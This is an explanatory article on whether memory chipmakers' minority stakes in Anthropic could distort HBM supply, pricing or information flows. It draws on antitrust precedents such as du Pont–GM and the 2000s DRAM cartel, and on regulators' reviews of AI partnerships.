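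However, the threat would be awkward to carry out. The HBM goes to Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, which buy much more memory than Anthropic and have their own contracts. A memory maker that cut their deliveries to put pressure on Anthropic would anger all of them. These customers could also give Anthropic other machines and let someone else wait. The threat would work better against Anthropic's own chip, if that chip goes into production and uses memory from only one company.

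A chipmaker with this sort of power would most likely ask for ordinary commercial terms, such as a higher price, a longer contract or, in Samsung's case, foundry orders. None of the three is reported to have tried to influence which models Anthropic releases or what it allows customers to do with them. They have an interest in these decisions because a developer that slows down for safety reasons buys less memory. But they had that interest before they bought shares, and the memory sales they could lose matter far more to them than 0.3% of Anthropic's profits.

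Other suppliers have much stronger ways to apply pressure. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries unlock more money, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. AMD, for example, has up to $2.5 billion still to invest, depending on milestones for its chips. Zinner notes that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights. None of the financing agreements that Anthropic published in October is with a memory maker.

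### When a supplier owns part of its customer

In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled that du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors, one of its customers, broke competition law. Du Pont supplied about two-thirds of GM's car paint and much of its fabric, and the court concluded that the shares had helped it win those orders over competing suppliers.

The same thing could happen in memory if the chipmakers' stakes led Anthropic to avoid suppliers that own no shares. Almost no other companies make HBM, but several compete in SSDs, which Micron's supply agreement covers, including Kioxia of Japan and SanDisk of the United States. However, du Pont had 23% of the votes at GM and close ties to its management, while a chipmaker with 0.3% of Anthropic and no votes has to win orders on price, quality and availability.

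The more common worry in 2026 is that a chipmaker might favour Anthropic and leave its rivals short of memory. Economists separate two effects of partial ownership. Control lets the owner change what the company does. A financial interest changes what the owner itself wants to do, even if it has no control at all. Since the chipmakers have no control, only the financial interest is relevant:

gain from refusing a rival = stake in Anthropic × Anthropic's extra profit

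The chipmaker will refuse to sell to the rival only if this gain exceeds what it loses by giving up the sale. In a shortage that loss can be small, because another customer will buy the memory at nearly the same price. The main reason to take the worry seriously in 2026 is that each of the three companies could sell almost anything it withheld to someone else.

Suppose a rival developer's supplier wants to buy $1 billion of HBM, enough for about 0.3 gigawatts. The chipmaker instead sells it to a buyer outside the AI model business, and the rival's machines arrive six months late. If the rival earns as much revenue per gigawatt as Anthropic does, it loses about $2.1 billion. If half of that revenue goes to Anthropic, and half of Anthropic's gain is profit, Anthropic earns an extra $525 million. The table shows how large a stake in Anthropic the chipmaker would need for the refusal to be worthwhile.

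| What the chipmaker gets for the HBM elsewhere | Cost of refusing the rival | Stake needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less | $10 million | 1.9% |
| 5% less | $50 million | 9.5% |
| 20% less | $200 million | 38% |
| No other buyer, so it loses an 80% profit margin | $800 million | over 100% |

A chipmaker that invested $3 billion in May bought 0.31% of Anthropic, so its gain would be about $1.6 million. It would turn the rival away only if the next customer offered at most 0.16% less. Counting affiliates' shares doesn't change this conclusion. SK Telecom's 38.6 million shares are about three-quarters of what an investor got for $3 billion in May, so the wider SK Group might have nearly twice the incentive of SK hynix alone, though much of the gain would go to SK Telecom's separate shareholders.

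The weakest assumption is that Anthropic keeps the rival's customers for only six months. If they stayed for five years, Anthropic's extra profit would be ten times as large and the chipmaker's gain would be $16 million, enough to justify accepting 1% less for the HBM. Small stakes could therefore change a close decision. But Anthropic would need spare computing capacity to serve those customers, and it may have none in a memory shortage. The rival might also get the HBM from one of the other two chipmakers.

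Partial ownership can also help a customer without hurting anyone, because a supplier that shares in the customer's profits has some reason to charge it less. But a chipmaker with a 0.31% stake gets back about 0.3 cents for each dollar it takes off the price, so Anthropic shouldn't expect a discount.

If all three chipmakers refused to sell HBM to the same Anthropic rival, that rival would have nowhere else to buy it, and the harm would be far greater than if only one refused. No chipmaker's stake gives it a reason to start such a boycott, and agreeing on one would be illegal.

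### What three competitors might learn from one customer

From about 1999 to 2002, Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix), Micron and other DRAM makers illegally agreed on the prices they would quote to large computer makers, including Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Apple and IBM. Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Two other makers, Infineon and Elpida, paid $160 million and $84 million, and several executives went to prison. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating with investigators. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million for the same cartel, but did not fine Micron because it had reported the others.

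The cartel's members needed to know what their competitors were quoting to each large customer. A customer that buys from all three chipmakers knows what each one quoted for its orders. If all three are also its shareholders and meet its managers regularly, they have more opportunities to learn each other's quotes.

Suppose Anthropic plans to buy 12 million HBM stacks and tells Micron that Samsung and SK hynix have agreed to supply only eight million. Micron would then know that nobody is competing for the other four million, and it could raise its price. The best protection against such a disclosure is Anthropic's own interest as a buyer, because it can push prices down by telling each supplier that competitors have offered plenty of memory for less.

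Demand forecasts are a subtler problem, because Anthropic has good reasons to share them with all three chipmakers. If all three receive the same forecast, each can guess more accurately how much its competitors will build, which makes it safer for them all to expand slowly. Customers could then pay more even if the chipmakers never agreed on anything. Competition law can do little about this as long as each chipmaker makes its own decision.

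The extra information is probably of little use to the three chipmakers. All three already tell investors how much of next year's output they have sold, and TrendForce publishes price forecasts for the whole industry. Anthropic accounts for perhaps 7 or 8% of HBM demand and negotiates very little of that itself. The chipmakers also share larger customers, such as Nvidia, and could learn from them without owning Anthropic shares.

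Suspicion of the chipmakers has nevertheless returned with high prices. In June 2026 plaintiffs in a federal court in California accused all three of fixing memory supply and prices, according to Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'*. The private lawsuit concerns the shortage in general and does not by itself prove collusion. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar American case over the price rises of 2016 and 2017, because the chipmakers' behaviour could just as well have come from separate decisions in a market with few sellers. The new plaintiffs will need better evidence than parallel price rises, such as cooperation from insiders, which prosecutors had in the 2000s.

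### What competition authorities have examined

No Korean, American or European authority appears to have opened an inquiry into the chipmakers' stakes in Anthropic by early December 2026. The closest official work is a study of cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, published in January 2025 by the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It covered three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the five companies to provide information a year earlier.

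The FTC study described the partnerships' terms and identified ways they might harm competition, but it did not decide whether the partnerships were lawful. Other developers might lose access to computing power and skilled engineers, the partners might find it costly to switch, and the cloud companies might see sensitive information that their competitors could not get. The table applies the study's main points to the chipmakers.

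| Feature | Cloud partnerships in the FTC study | The three chipmakers, on disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's rights | some rights to be consulted, and some control or exclusivity | none known |
| Spending the money with the investor | developers had to spend much of it on the investor's cloud | no such requirement known |
| Sensitive information | technical and financial details shared | Micron studies Claude's workloads |
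| Cost of switching | software and data tied to one cloud | low for standard DRAM and SSDs, higher for custom HBM |
| Competition with the developer | cloud companies sell their own AI models | chipmakers mainly sell parts |

By these measures, the chipmakers' investments are much less worrying than the cloud partnerships. The one clear similarity is Micron's access to information, but Micron does not sell a rival to Claude. The greater risk would be that Anthropic's information could reach another developer through Micron, or that another developer's secrets could reach Anthropic.

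Authorities elsewhere have mostly let the larger partnerships stand. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it had no grounds for a full merger investigation of either Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic. It found that Google had not gained "material influence", the lowest level of control that British merger law covers. The US Department of Justice had wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including its Anthropic shares, in its case over Google's search monopoly. In March 2025 it dropped that demand and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

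The absence of an inquiry is only weak evidence that the stakes are harmless, because the chipmakers' purchases may not have required a filing. American companies must notify the authorities of large share purchases only when the shares carry votes for directors. South Korea generally requires notice at 20% of a company's voting shares, or 15% if the company is listed, and EU merger law applies when an investor gains control. An authority could still investigate under general competition law if it suspected the chipmakers of using their stakes to exclude rivals or exchange information.

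Governments were paying attention to the memory shortage itself. In July, chipmakers urged the White House to avoid broad intervention in the memory market (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). Their lobbying suggests they thought intervention was possible.

### Rival developers' memory deals

Anthropic's largest rivals can also deal directly with the memory makers. OpenAI has letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix, and Google has bought HBM for its TPUs for years. A chipmaker that signed an exclusive deal with Anthropic would lose a lot of business, and none of the three has announced one.

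This is a good answer for OpenAI and Google, though OpenAI's letters are not binding orders. It is weaker for a small developer that wants to build its own servers. A start-up can't offer a chipmaker billions of dollars in deposits or promise to buy for five years, so in a shortage it waits or pays more. Most small developers rent from cloud companies instead and depend on the capacity those companies make available. They would have the same trouble if Samsung, SK hynix and Micron sold all their Anthropic shares, because supply would still be scarce and long contracts would still put larger buyers first.

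Delivery records would be the best test of favouritism. If memory for the machines that run Claude regularly arrived on time while rivals that had offered the same price and terms waited, it would be reasonable to suspect that the stakes were the reason. The chipmakers don't publish those records, but an authority with the powers that the FTC used in its study could demand them.
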